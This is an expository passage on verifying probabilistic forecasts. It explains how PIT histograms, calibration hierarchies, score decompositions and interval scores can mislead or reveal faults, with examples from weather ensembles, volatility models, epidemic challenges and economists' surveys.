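### A U shape from two opposite biases

A U-shaped histogram can come from forecasts with the right spread. Suppose Dan states the correct standard deviation, but his forecasts are one standard deviation too high half the time and one too low the other half. When he is too high, 39% of PIT values are below 0.1 and 1% are above 0.9. When he is too low, these shares are reversed. Overall, 20% of outcomes fall in each outer tenth of his forecast distributions, so his 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes.

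Dan's histogram is almost identical to Ben's. Its five bars contain 30%, 14%, 12%, 14% and 30% of his outcomes, compared with 29%, 14%, 13%, 14% and 29% for Ben.

Ben should widen his intervals. If Dan widened his by 41% to match the size of his errors, they would contain 79% of outcomes and his histogram would look nearly flat, but every forecast would still have the wrong centre. If his forecasts are too high in summer and too low in winter, he would do better to lower the summer forecasts and raise the winter ones. Intervals of the original width would then contain 80% of outcomes.

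Thomas Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that a U-shaped rank histogram, which meteorologists commonly attribute to too little variability in the ensemble, can also be a sign of conditional bias.

In the simulation where Dirkson and Buehner halved an ensemble's exaggerated departures from normal weather, the rank histogram was also U-shaped at first. Adding random noise to the members made the histogram flat, so a forecasting centre that judged the change by the histogram would have counted it as a success. But the noise also raised the members' overall variance from 4 to 4.6, further from the actual weather's variance of 1.

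An analyst can look for opposite biases by drawing a separate histogram for each season, region or level of the forecast. Dan's would slope down in summer and up in winter. The groups must depend only on information available when he made the forecasts, because sorting by outcome makes even ideal forecasts look biased. If nothing known in advance separates the two groups, Dan can't correct each bias separately, and widening his intervals is a reasonable response to the extra uncertainty.

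### Flat histograms from poor forecasts

The opposite mistake is to trust forecasts because their histogram is flat. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared four forecasters, all familiar from earlier examples: the ideal one, the climatological one who always quotes the long-run climate, the unfocused one, and Hamill's master forecaster with three flawed students. All four had essentially flat PIT histograms:

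| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

The climatological forecaster's histogram is flat because, over many days, the outcomes follow the long-run distribution. The forecasts are therefore correct, but they ignore useful information.

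Hamill's forecaster has a nearly flat histogram because the students' errors cancel out. The share of outcomes in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution is 21.7% for the student whose forecasts are too high, 3.7% for the one whose forecasts are too low, and 4.8% for the one whose distributions are too wide, which averages to 10.1%. Together, the two biased students produce a U-shaped histogram, while the third produces a hump-shaped one. The combined histogram is so close to flat that the problem is not clearly visible even with 10,000 outcomes.

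Another check, which can reveal flaws in some of these forecasters, is to compare the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. In the simulation, the outcomes have a variance of 2. The averaged distribution has a variance of 2.5 for the unfocused forecaster and 2.4 for Hamill's, so both overstate how much the outcomes vary overall. The climatological forecaster passes this check too, and only the greater width of its intervals distinguishes its forecasts from the ideal ones.

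Flat histograms can also hide faults in weather ensembles. Dirkson and Buehner simulated an ensemble whose spread matched its error but whose members varied too much, and its rank histogram was flat. Their settings imply that the outcome typically fell near the 2nd percentile of the forecast when the ensemble mean was two standard deviations above its usual value, and near the 98th when the mean was two standard deviations below. Separate histograms for high and low forecasts would reveal the fault.

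The same happened in the part of the southeastern United States where Canada's ensemble overstated the chance of very warm days. Its rank histogram there became roughly flat after Dirkson and Buehner removed the average bias.

### Which kinds of calibration imply which

A flat PIT histogram is one of several kinds of calibration. As with intervals, they differ mainly in which forecasts the analyst groups together. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, set out how they are related. These are the main ones for numerical outcomes:

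| Kind of calibration | Forecasts grouped together | What must be true of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Those with the same full distribution | They follow that distribution |
| Quantile calibration | Those with the same value for a given percentile, such as a 90th percentile of 25 | The stated share, here 90%, is at or below that value |
| Threshold calibration | Those with the same probability of staying at or below a fixed value | The stated share stays at or below it |
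| Probabilistic calibration | All forecasts | Their PIT values are uniform |
| Marginal calibration | All forecasts | They follow the average of the forecast distributions |

Auto-calibration implies all the others. For continuous quantities, quantile calibration implies probabilistic calibration, because if 90% of outcomes are at or below the 90th percentile in every group, the same is true overall, and likewise for every other percentile. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration for a similar reason.

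These implications do not hold in reverse. The unfocused forecaster has uniform PIT values but meets none of the other four definitions. Resin and colleagues also list a forecaster who meets every definition except auto-calibration, so passing the other four checks would not prove that users can take each distribution at face value.

Auto-calibration is as hard to check for full distributions of numerical outcomes as for intervals. Isotonic calibration, the compromise described earlier, implies both quantile and threshold calibration. Resin and colleagues recommend combining checks based on different definitions of calibration, since one check may detect a fault that another misses.

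A forecast of a yes-or-no outcome is a single probability, and auto-calibration, threshold calibration and probabilistic calibration are equivalent for such forecasts. An analyst can check all three by comparing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that choosing the sharpest calibrated forecasts leads to the ideal forecast, if calibration is defined strictly enough.

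A flat PIT histogram does not guarantee that a forecaster states the right uncertainty on each occasion. Suppose risky occasions, with a true variance of 1, alternate with safe ones, with a true variance of 0.01. Following a recipe by Gneiting and colleagues, a forecaster could state a variance of 0.52 on risky occasions and 0.13 on safe ones and still have a perfectly flat histogram. The average stated variance would be 0.33, compared with 0.51 for the ideal forecaster. Choosing the sharper forecasts would therefore favor the over-confident forecaster, who states only about half the true variance on risky occasions.

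Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, objected that the four-forecaster example was unrealistic for time series and a poor basis for calling existing checks inadequate. The example simulates each day's weather independently of the day before. In real weather, warm spells last, so a forecaster who always quoted the long-run climate would have runs of high PIT values. Mitchell and Wallis define complete calibration as PIT values that are both uniform and independent, and a test of independence could detect such a forecaster.

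Tsyplakov (2011) replied in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that this definition is too narrow. Forecasters may use information besides the past values of the series, and they can use it badly yet still produce uniform and independent PIT values. However, when forecasts overlap, their PIT values are normally correlated even if the forecasts are ideal.

Tsyplakov also showed that the conjecture is true if "calibrated" means auto-calibrated. The reasoning is easiest to follow when the measure of sharpness is the stated variance:

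1. For an auto-calibrated forecaster, the stated variance equals the actual variance of the outcomes that follow each forecast.
2. The ideal forecaster uses all the available information, which may divide the occasions behind each of those forecasts into smaller groups.
3. Dividing occasions into smaller groups can only lower the average variance within groups, or leave it unchanged.

Therefore, no auto-calibrated forecaster with the same information can be sharper on average than the ideal one. The ideal and climatological forecasters are both auto-calibrated, so the climatological forecaster cannot be the sharper of the two on average. The forecaster with the risky and safe occasions is not auto-calibrated, so that example does not contradict the result.

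The principle is still hard to apply because real forecasts are rarely auto-calibrated, as Tsyplakov conceded to its critics. Tsyplakov prefers to compare forecasters by a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected score when they state the true probabilities. Such a score reflects both calibration and sharpness, so an analyst can use it to rank forecasters even when none of them is perfectly calibrated.

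## Splitting a score into its faults

The earlier checks can detect bias or over-confidence, but they do not measure how much each fault worsens performance. A score assigns a number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and the average of these numbers measures overall performance. Splitting that average into parts shows how much of it comes from each fault. This amount can be tiny even when the fault is statistically clear. Forecasts can also perform badly without any detectable fault.

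### Squared error in three parts

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, which fits a straight line to outcomes plotted against forecasts, splits the mean squared error exactly:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − slope)² × variance of forecasts + variance around the line

In the ten-forecast example, the mean squared error is 77 / 10 = 7.70. The variances here divide by 10, so that the parts add up to the total:

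| Part | Calculation | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias | (−1.5)² | 2.25 | 29% |
| Wrong slope | (1 − 0.7606)² × 33 | 1.89 | 25% |
| Unexplained scatter | 35.6 / 10 | 3.56 | 46% |

The first two parts are the reductions in mean squared error from two corrections. Lowering every forecast by 1.5 would have reduced the error to 5.45. Correcting the slope as well, by issuing 3.05 + 0.76 × forecast, would have reduced it to 3.56.

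These improvements are overstated because the analyst fitted the line to the same ten outcomes. Even ideal forecasts show some bias and tilt by chance. With this much scatter, each part would average about 0.45 in samples of ten. The example's parts are four or five times that size, but chance can still have a large effect with only ten forecasts.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

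The same idea works for scores other than squared error. The analyst compares three sets of forecasts, using a score for which lower is better:

- the original forecasts
- recalibrated forecasts, which correct the originals according to how outcomes related to them
- a constant forecast, such as the average of all the outcomes

Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration improves the score. Discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant one, and it measures how well the forecasts separate high outcomes from low ones. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. It depends only on how much the outcomes vary, so it is the same for every forecaster and has nothing to do with the uncertainty a forecaster states. Together:

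average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In the ten-forecast example, the three sets of forecasts have mean squared errors of 7.70, 3.56 and 22.65. Miscalibration is therefore 4.14, the sum of the bias and slope parts, and discrimination is 19.09:

4.14 − 19.09 + 22.65 = 7.70

The forecasts were biased, but they still contained a lot of information about which outcomes would be high.

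A forecaster can do well on one part and badly on the other. Suppose a shop's sales depend on weather, advertising and luck, which are independent and each contribute a variance of 1. One forecaster knows only the effect of weather and states it correctly. Another knows the effects of weather and advertising but overstates each by 50%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Mean squared error |
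|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only, stated correctly | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Weather and advertising, exaggerated | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The second forecaster has smaller errors than the first, even though, with enough data, only the first would pass a calibration test. Because the second forecaster knows more, its errors would stay smaller unless it exaggerated by more than 71%.

### A volatility model that fails the test and scores best

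This conflict arises in practice, as Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, show with 3,617 daily forecasts for futures on the S&P 500 share index, from 2008 to the start of 2022. They compare three methods:

- HAR predicts volatility from price movements within each trading day.
- GARCH uses only daily returns.
- Historical simulation takes the worst 1% of the previous 250 daily returns as its guide to the next day.

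Some of the forecasts are for the variance of the day's return. Others are for its 1% quantile, the loss that should be exceeded on only one day in a hundred. Banks call this quantile Value-at-Risk. The p-values come from a Mincer–Zarnowitz test, in a version for quantiles where needed:

| Forecast | p-value | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, HAR | 0.001 | 1.775 | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 |
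| Variance, GARCH | 0.991 | 2.522 | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 |
| 1% quantile, HAR | 0.003 | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| 1% quantile, GARCH | 0.006 | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
| 1% quantile, historical simulation | 0.321 | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

Variance forecasts and quantile forecasts need different scores, so the figures are comparable only within each group. For variances, the score is outcome/forecast − ln(outcome/forecast) − 1, which is zero when the forecast equals the outcome. For the 1% quantile, each unit by which the return falls below the forecast adds 0.99 to the score, and each unit above it adds 0.01.

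The test clearly rejects the HAR variance forecasts and does not reject the GARCH forecasts, but HAR scores much better. HAR's miscalibration is only 0.034, about 2% of its score. With thousands of forecasts, a test can detect a fault too small to matter. The information HAR uses from the day's price movements improves its score many times more than the miscalibration worsens it.

For the 1% quantile, historical simulation is the only method that passes, but it has by far the worst score. Its forecasts change slowly, so they contain little information about which days will be dangerous. HAR's miscalibration is more serious here. Losses exceeded its forecast on 2.3% of days, compared with 1.3% for historical simulation and a target of 1%. Correcting this would lower HAR's score from 4.018 to 3.748. HAR's lead over GARCH on this task is small and, unlike the other differences in score, not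 significant at the 1% level.

Dimitriadis and Puke see banking regulation's heavy reliance on calibration tests as a serious shortcoming. A regulator could reject the most informative model and accept one that reacts slowly to a crisis. A nearly constant forecast passes such tests easily, because only its level has to be right.

Part of the problem is the choice of calibration test. Another test in the same comparison checks whether the chance of an excessive loss depends on what happened over the previous four days. It rejects historical simulation (p = 0.002) as well as HAR, so a regulator who used it would have approved neither model.

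### Testing the parts

Until recently, analysts had no formal way to judge whether two forecasters' miscalibration or discrimination differed by more than chance. Dimitriadis and Puke provide tests for both. Testing these differences is difficult because neither part can be negative. Even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, their estimated miscalibration is slightly above zero, and the difference between the two estimates does not follow a normal distribution.

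Their test of equal miscalibration therefore combines three p-values:

1. Test whether the two amounts of miscalibration differ, assuming that both are above zero.
2. Test separately whether each forecaster's miscalibration is zero. Take the smaller of these two p-values and double it.
3. Report the larger of the results from steps 1 and 2, or 1 if the result exceeds 1.

If step 1 gives 0.03 and the separate tests give 0.40 and 0.01, doubling the smaller of those two gives 0.02. The final p-value is the larger of 0.03 and 0.02, which is 0.03. A significant result therefore requires both a clear difference and clear evidence that at least one forecaster is miscalibrated. The test of equal discrimination works the same way.

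In simulations with 500 forecasts of a mean, the tests gave false alarms no more often than intended, and in many cases less often. When two forecasters differed in only one part of the score, the test of that part detected the difference more often than the usual comparison of average scores did, because random variation in the other part did not obscure it.

Splitting a score can reveal a significant difference between forecasters when the total score does not. Dimitriadis and Puke compared US inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers over 154 quarters, from 1982 to 2020. The professionals' mean squared error was lower, but not significantly so (p = 0.284). Miscalibration was similar in the two surveys, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination (p = 0.037). The consumers' forecasts showed no significant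 discrimination.

The result is plausible because professionals follow more data than consumers. But testing the total and both parts gives three chances of a false alarm, so a p-value of 0.037 is only moderate evidence. The sample also ends before the high inflation that followed the pandemic.

### A straight line or an isotonic curve

The size of each part depends on how the analyst recalibrates the forecasts. Recent work has mostly used isotonic regression, the stepped curve that never falls as the forecast rises. In the ten-forecast example, the two methods give quite different answers:

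| Recalibration | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.14 | 19.09 |
| Isotonic curve | 6.25 | 21.20 |

The isotonic curve fits chance variation that the line does not. This inflates both parts by the same amount, so the forecasts seem worse calibrated and more informative than they are.

Dimitriadis and Puke prefer the straight line for this reason. The overfitting is particularly harmful when forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, because most of the estimated miscalibration is then noise. A significance test would also need a theory of how isotonic estimates of these parts vary in time series, which statisticians don't have. A regression can include other variables, such as the previous day's outcome, if the analyst wants to test a stricter kind of calibration. Both methods guarantee that neither part is negative, provided the analyst fits them by minimising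 the same score that the decomposition uses. Sorting forecasts into bins doesn't guarantee this.

The main objection to the line is that it misses curved patterns. In the earlier curved five-point example, linear miscalibration is zero, while isotonic miscalibration is 2.8, the whole mean squared error. But an isotonic curve fits any five rising outcomes perfectly, whether or not the pattern is real.

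Dimitriadis and Puke found no evidence of curvature in their applications. If the plot suggests a bend, an analyst can add the square of the forecast to the regression. The line is safer with a few hundred forecasts or fewer, but with thousands it is useful to compare the two methods.

### The interval score

The scores so far apply to single numbers, such as a mean or a quantile. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, applies to a whole interval:

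interval score = width + (2/α) × distance below the lower limit + (2/α) × distance above the upper limit

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. It is 0.2 for an 80% interval, so each unit beyond a limit adds a penalty of 10. An outcome inside the interval incurs no penalty. An outcome below the lower limit means the forecast was too high, so Becker and colleagues call that term a penalty for over-prediction and the other a penalty for under-prediction.

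The factor 2/α gives the forecaster a reason to state the right interval. Raising the upper limit of an 80% interval by one unit always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 10 whenever the outcome is beyond the new limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

In the ten-forecast example, every 80% interval is 5.13 wide. Four outcomes fall below their intervals, by 0.44, 1.44, 2.44 and 1.44. The average score is 10.87. Slightly more than half of that is penalty, all of it for over-prediction.

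Shifting every interval down by 1.5 reduces the score to 7.00. The width stays the same, and the remaining penalties are split equally between the two directions. Shifting each interval by the average of the other nine errors, which is fairer, gives a score of 8.64. That shift halved the coverage, but it changes the score much less because most of the extra misses are narrow.

The score also distinguishes the sales forecasters who had equal coverage. Sales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The table gives long-run averages for 80% intervals, rounded, so some rows do not add up exactly:

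| Forecaster | Width | Over-prediction penalty | Under-prediction penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 25.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 35.1 |
| Anna: too high | 25.6 | 27.4 | 0.4 | 53.4 |
| Ben: too narrow | 16.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 39.1 |
| Clara: too wide | 38.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40.5 |

Anna's bias adds 18 points to the ideal score, and Ben's over-confidence adds only 4. Widening Anna's intervals until their coverage was almost right would still leave her score at 48.1, whereas lowering her forecasts by 10 would reduce it to 35.1.

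Even an ideal forecaster incurs penalties, because an 80% interval should miss a fifth of outcomes and every miss is penalized. These penalties make up more than a quarter of the ideal score. An analyst should therefore compare penalties with those of a correct forecast, not with zero. In the ten-forecast example, a correct normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2 would average a penalty of about 0.95 for over-prediction, compared with the actual 5.75.

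### The weighted interval score

Many epidemic forecasters publish a median and several intervals instead of a full distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine these into one number. For K intervals:

weighted interval score = [½ × |outcome − median| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½)

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the penalties, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside an interval adds the same amount to the score, whatever the interval's level. The width of a 98% interval gets little weight, because α is only 0.02. With many evenly spaced levels, the result approximates the continuous ranked probability score, a common measure of the distance between a forecast distribution and the outcome. That score has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast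 is a single number.

The score has three parts. Dispersion comes from the widths of the intervals. The over-prediction and under-prediction parts come from the penalties, together with the distance from the median in the matching direction. Using only the median and the 80% interval, the ten-forecast example scores 1.49:

| Part | Ten-forecast example | Correct normal forecast, standard deviation 2 |
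|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Over-prediction | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| Under-prediction | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The dispersion part can be large because the outcome is hard to predict, even when the forecaster has not overstated the uncertainty. If the outcome becomes twice as hard to predict, a correct forecaster doubles the width of every interval, which doubles the dispersion part. To tell whether the intervals are too wide, the analyst must also check coverage or PIT values.

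Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two models that forecast influenza in the United States one week ahead during the 2016–17 season. Their intervals had similar average widths. The first model's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes and the second's contained all of them, so both models overstated the uncertainty. The second model was more clearly miscalibrated, but it had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 percentage points compared with 0.35, because its forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

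### What over-confidence costs depends on the score

The weighted interval score is fairly lenient towards over-confidence. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. This score becomes extremely bad if the forecaster gave that outcome almost no chance.

Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 26.8. If the count turns out to be 190, the weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the second forecast (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer to 190. The logarithmic score favours the first, because its wider distribution gave 190 a slightly higher probability.

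Among 26 models in the 2016–17 influenza challenge, two had accurate central forecasts but put too little probability in the tails. They ranked comparatively well on the interval-based scores and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, suggest that someone planning hospital capacity might prefer the logarithmic score, because in that setting it is better to be too cautious than too confident. A decomposition measures how much a fault worsens one particular score, which may differ from how much it harms the person using the forecast.

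### Did the West Nile forecasts under-predict?

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a challenge in 2022 to forecast severe cases of West Nile virus, which mosquitoes spread. Eight teams forecast the year's cases in each of about 3,100 counties, giving 23 quantiles for each. The organisers also combined the forecasts into an ensemble and added simple models based on past case numbers.

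Harp, Holcomb and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the 2022 West Nile virus forecasting challenge, USA*, split each model's weighted interval score into its parts. On average, 53% of the score came from under-prediction, 36% from dispersion and 11% from over-prediction. They concluded that most models were biased towards under-prediction. Three models differed. Dispersion was the largest part for two, including the model with the worst score, and over-prediction was narrowly the largest for the third.

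Bosse and colleagues warn that a high value for over-prediction or under-prediction does not establish a systematic bias, because even a well-calibrated forecast can have unequal amounts of the two. For example, when a forecast is for a skewed quantity such as case counts, the outcome can be far above the upper limit of an interval, but it can't be far below the lower limit if that limit is close to zero.

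The effect can be large. The table gives the shares for perfect forecasts of two kinds of quantity, assuming many evenly spaced intervals. The exponential distribution is a standard example of a skewed distribution, with many small values and few large ones.

| | Under-prediction | Dispersion | Over-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts, normal distribution | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| Perfect forecasts, exponential distribution | 50% | 39% | 11% |
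| West Nile forecasts, average | 53% | 36% | 11% |

The West Nile shares are almost the same as those of perfect forecasts for an exponentially distributed quantity. The match is partly a coincidence, because most counties had no cases and the organisers scored log(count + 1), which reduces the skew. But it shows that unbiased forecasts can produce shares like these.

The other evidence for under-prediction has the same weakness. The ensemble's county medians added up to 425 cases, and the country reported 826. The median was zero in about nine out of ten counties, and a count can't be lower than that. Medians of skewed quantities also usually add up to less than the expected total. If each of 100 counties has a 10% chance of one case, every median is zero but the expected total is ten.

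The models may really have under-predicted. A better test would count how often cases exceeded the upper quantiles, such as the 90th percentile, and compare that frequency with the stated probability, allowing for counts being whole numbers.

Taking logarithms also affects the split between the parts. If 100 cases occur, a forecast of 200 counts as twice as bad as a forecast of 50 on the original scale, because it is wrong by 100 cases rather than 50. On the logarithmic scale, the two errors are practically equal. Logarithms therefore give less weight to forecasts that are too high by many cases. Harp and colleagues used them to keep the places with the highest counts from dominating the average. Bracher and colleagues had argued that such places deserve more weight, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is worse than forecasting two when four occur.

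### Cooke's objections

The risk analyst Roger Cooke objected to using these scores to compare experts. Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, considers a quantity that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. These are the expected interval scores, where lower is better:

| Interval | Stated level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% | 0.95 |
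| 0.1 to 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 40% | 0.83 |

The first two intervals have the same width and coverage, but different scores. The last is a single point that has no chance of containing the outcome 40% of the time, yet it scores better than a correct 90% interval. Cooke finds it counterintuitive that a narrow interval can make up for such over-confidence.

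Most of these comparisons are between intervals at different levels, whose scores are not on a common scale. Cooke acknowledges that requiring everyone to state 90% intervals rules out the single-point example, since claiming 90% for that point would give a score of 5. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected the forecasts that Bracher and colleagues had in mind, fixes the levels for all teams. Even at the 40% level, the single point scores worse than the correct interval from 0.3 to 0.7, which has an expected score of 0.70. The difference between the first two intervals is also intentional, because the score is meant for central intervals, which should miss equally often on each side, and every miss of the interval from 0.1 to 1 is on the same side.

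Cooke also objects, more convincingly, that a score averaged over single forecasts can miss overwhelming evidence against an expert. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. With squared error, every toss scores 0.25 whether it lands heads or tails, so the average is 0.25 even if all 100 land heads.

Decomposing a score separates miscalibration from the uncertainty in the outcomes. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. If 50 land heads, 50% is the best constant forecast, so uncertainty is 0.25 and miscalibration is zero. If all 100 land heads, the best constant forecast is 100%, which scores zero, so uncertainty is zero and miscalibration is 0.25. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but the parts show that the expert was right in the first and badly wrong in the second.

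### Isolating miscalibration in the interval score

Even the ideal forecaster incurs penalties in the interval score, so the penalties reflect bad luck as well as real faults. Allen and colleagues separate the two by applying the division into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty to intervals. Miscalibration is how much their isotonic corrections improve the average interval score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected intervals score than a constant interval, which for 90% intervals runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all the outcomes.

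The corrected intervals also miss a tenth of outcomes and are penalized for those misses, so the subtraction removes the penalties that even a well-calibrated forecaster would incur. In the long run, miscalibration is zero only if the intervals are isotonically calibrated, which is a stricter requirement than correct overall coverage.

Their simulation with the unfocused forecaster gave these results:

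| Forecaster | Interval score | Average width | Average width after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.23 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 5.92 | 4.65 | 4.56 |
| Unfocused | 4.56 | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| One unit too high or too low at random | 6.55 | 3.29 | 3.86 |
| Right size, wrong sign | 14.55 | 3.29 | 4.56 |

The forecaster who is randomly too high or too low scores worse than the climatological one because miscalibration worsens the score more than discrimination improves it. The corrected intervals show that this forecaster still had useful information. They have the right coverage and an average width of 3.86, compared with 4.56 for a constant interval.

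The forecaster with the wrong sign knows each case's mean exactly but reports its negative. The isotonic method assigns this forecaster zero discrimination, because the fitted curve can never fall as the forecast rises, and the best such curve here is flat. A linear regression would have a slope of −1, showing that the forecasts are fully informative once reversed. Allen and colleagues consider such reversed forecasts unlikely in practice.

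The method also gave a result that coverage and width would have missed. For the comments on 8,190 Facebook posts, three of the prediction methods had 90% intervals with nearly perfect coverage:

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local random forest | 90% | 1.62 | 7.56 |
| Conformal neural network | 90% | 1.11 | 6.17 |
| Quantile neural network | 89% | 1.57 | 4.34 |

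The quantile network has a much better score than the conformal network, although the conformal network has the narrowest intervals and researchers often use width to compare methods with correct coverage. Penalties for misses account for 2.77 of the quantile network's score, compared with 5.06 for the conformal network and 5.94 for the random forest. The decomposition shows that the random forest's intervals were informative but badly miscalibrated, despite their perfect overall coverage.

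The division into parts is less certain for the two neural networks, because isotonic regression could rank only about 60% of their pairs of intervals, compared with 97% for the random forest. The total scores do not depend on the ranking.

Small samples are a greater problem. For the test scores, miscalibration exceeded discrimination for most methods, so a constant interval would have scored better than those methods. However, the constant interval's limits come from the same 433 outcomes it is scored on, an advantage no real forecaster has.

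## What the checks have found in human and professional forecasts

Economists, chief financial officers and laboratory volunteers all tend to understate uncertainty. The extent depends on how far ahead they forecast and how researchers ask the question. Some of the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests.

### Two studies of one survey

The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks US economists for probabilities as well as point forecasts. The form divides possible rates of growth or inflation into ranges, such as 1% to 2%, and each economist gives a percentage chance for each one. Researchers have tested these answers for over-confidence in two ways.

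Campbell and Moore took the simpler approach of comparing the economists' confidence with how often they were right, in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The paper covers 16,559 forecasts made since 1968, The Irish Times reported. The economists were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. There was little evidence of optimistic bias, according to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal.

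Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, instead used the ratio of squared errors to stated variance, which should average 1. They applied it to forecasts of annual growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, made one to eight quarters ahead.

Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post by Del Negro, reports ratios between 2 and 4 for forecasts made one to two years ahead. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, 80% intervals would contain only 64% of outcomes at a ratio of 2 and 48% at a ratio of 4. For horizons under a year, the ratios were below 1, so the economists slightly overstated their uncertainty.

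These estimates are imprecise. For growth, the ratio was significantly above 1 only at horizons longer than six quarters. For inflation, the 90% bands included 1 at every horizon, so the data do not establish that the economists were over-confident. Excluding the pandemic changed the size of the long-horizon ratios but not the general pattern.

Campbell and Moore's comparison is a count of hits, so it ignores the size of the misses, unlike the variance ratio. Either measure can mistake bias for over-confidence. Suppose an economist gives a 53% chance to growth between 2% and 3%, using a normal distribution centred on 2.5%. The implied standard deviation is 0.69. Two different faults would each make such forecasts right only 23% of the time:

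| Fault | What the errors look like | Average squared error / stated variance |
|---|---|---|
| Too little stated uncertainty | Centred on zero, standard deviation 1.71 | 6.1 |
| Bias | About one point too high on average, standard deviation 0.69 | 3.0 |

Campbell and Moore's data show no optimistic bias, so a constant bias of this kind is unlikely there. The forecasts could still have biases that cancel out, such as being too high before recessions and too low in recoveries.

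Bassetti and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the long-horizon ratios. Forecasters may rely on a wrong model and ignore the chance that it is wrong, and the resulting bias grows the further ahead they forecast. If they cannot tell the direction of the bias in advance, they should state more uncertainty.

The number of forecasts is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because the same surprises affect all the economists' forecasts and there have been fewer than 60 annual figures for each quantity since 1968. Bassetti and colleagues allowed for shared surprises in their standard errors, which is one reason their bands are so wide.

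### Turning survey answers into distributions

The variance ratio requires a stated variance, but the economists give only the probabilities of a few ranges. So researchers have to fit a distribution to these answers, and the choice of distribution can change the result a lot.

Suppose an economist gives a 100% chance to inflation between 2% and 3%, and inflation turns out to be 3.5%, one point above the middle of the range. The same answer is compatible with very different ratios:

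| Assumed distribution | Stated variance | Squared error / stated variance |
|---|---|---|
| A triangle that peaks in the middle of the range | 0.042 | 24 |
| Every value in the range equally likely | 0.083 | 12 |
| Normal, if the economist rounded a 10% chance on each side down to zero | 0.152 | 6.6 |

Many researchers fit a beta distribution, which has a fixed lowest and highest value. Doing so treats a stated probability of zero as exact, although economists often round. Nearly all the probabilities in the examples Bassetti and colleagues show are round numbers. The lowest and highest ranges on the form also pose a problem, because they have no outer limit. In late 2008, one economist put 80% of the probability for 2009 inflation in the lowest range. That answer gives almost no information about how severe a deflation the economist thought possible.

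Bassetti and colleagues treat each economist's stated probabilities as a rounded, noisy version of what that economist believes. They model each belief as a mixture of two normal distributions and estimate all the beliefs together, so that answers from similar economists help fill in missing detail. They estimate that economists understated long-horizon uncertainty by about half as much as a beta distribution implies.

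The paper also cites a study by Glas and Hartmann, who separated economists who round their probabilities from those who do not. Only those who rounded tended to understate uncertainty, especially at long horizons. Some of the apparent over-confidence may therefore come from how economists report their probabilities.

The newer method also relies on assumptions, which matter most when an economist's answers contain little information. The main results changed little when the researchers halved or doubled the assumed noise, or used three normal distributions instead of two.

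Coarse ranges may also help explain the excess uncertainty at short horizons. By the last survey of the year, the economists have seen growth figures for the first three quarters. An economist who is sure of annual growth to within a tenth of a point can only assign 100% to a range that may be a full point wide, and a distribution fitted to that answer may be too wide.

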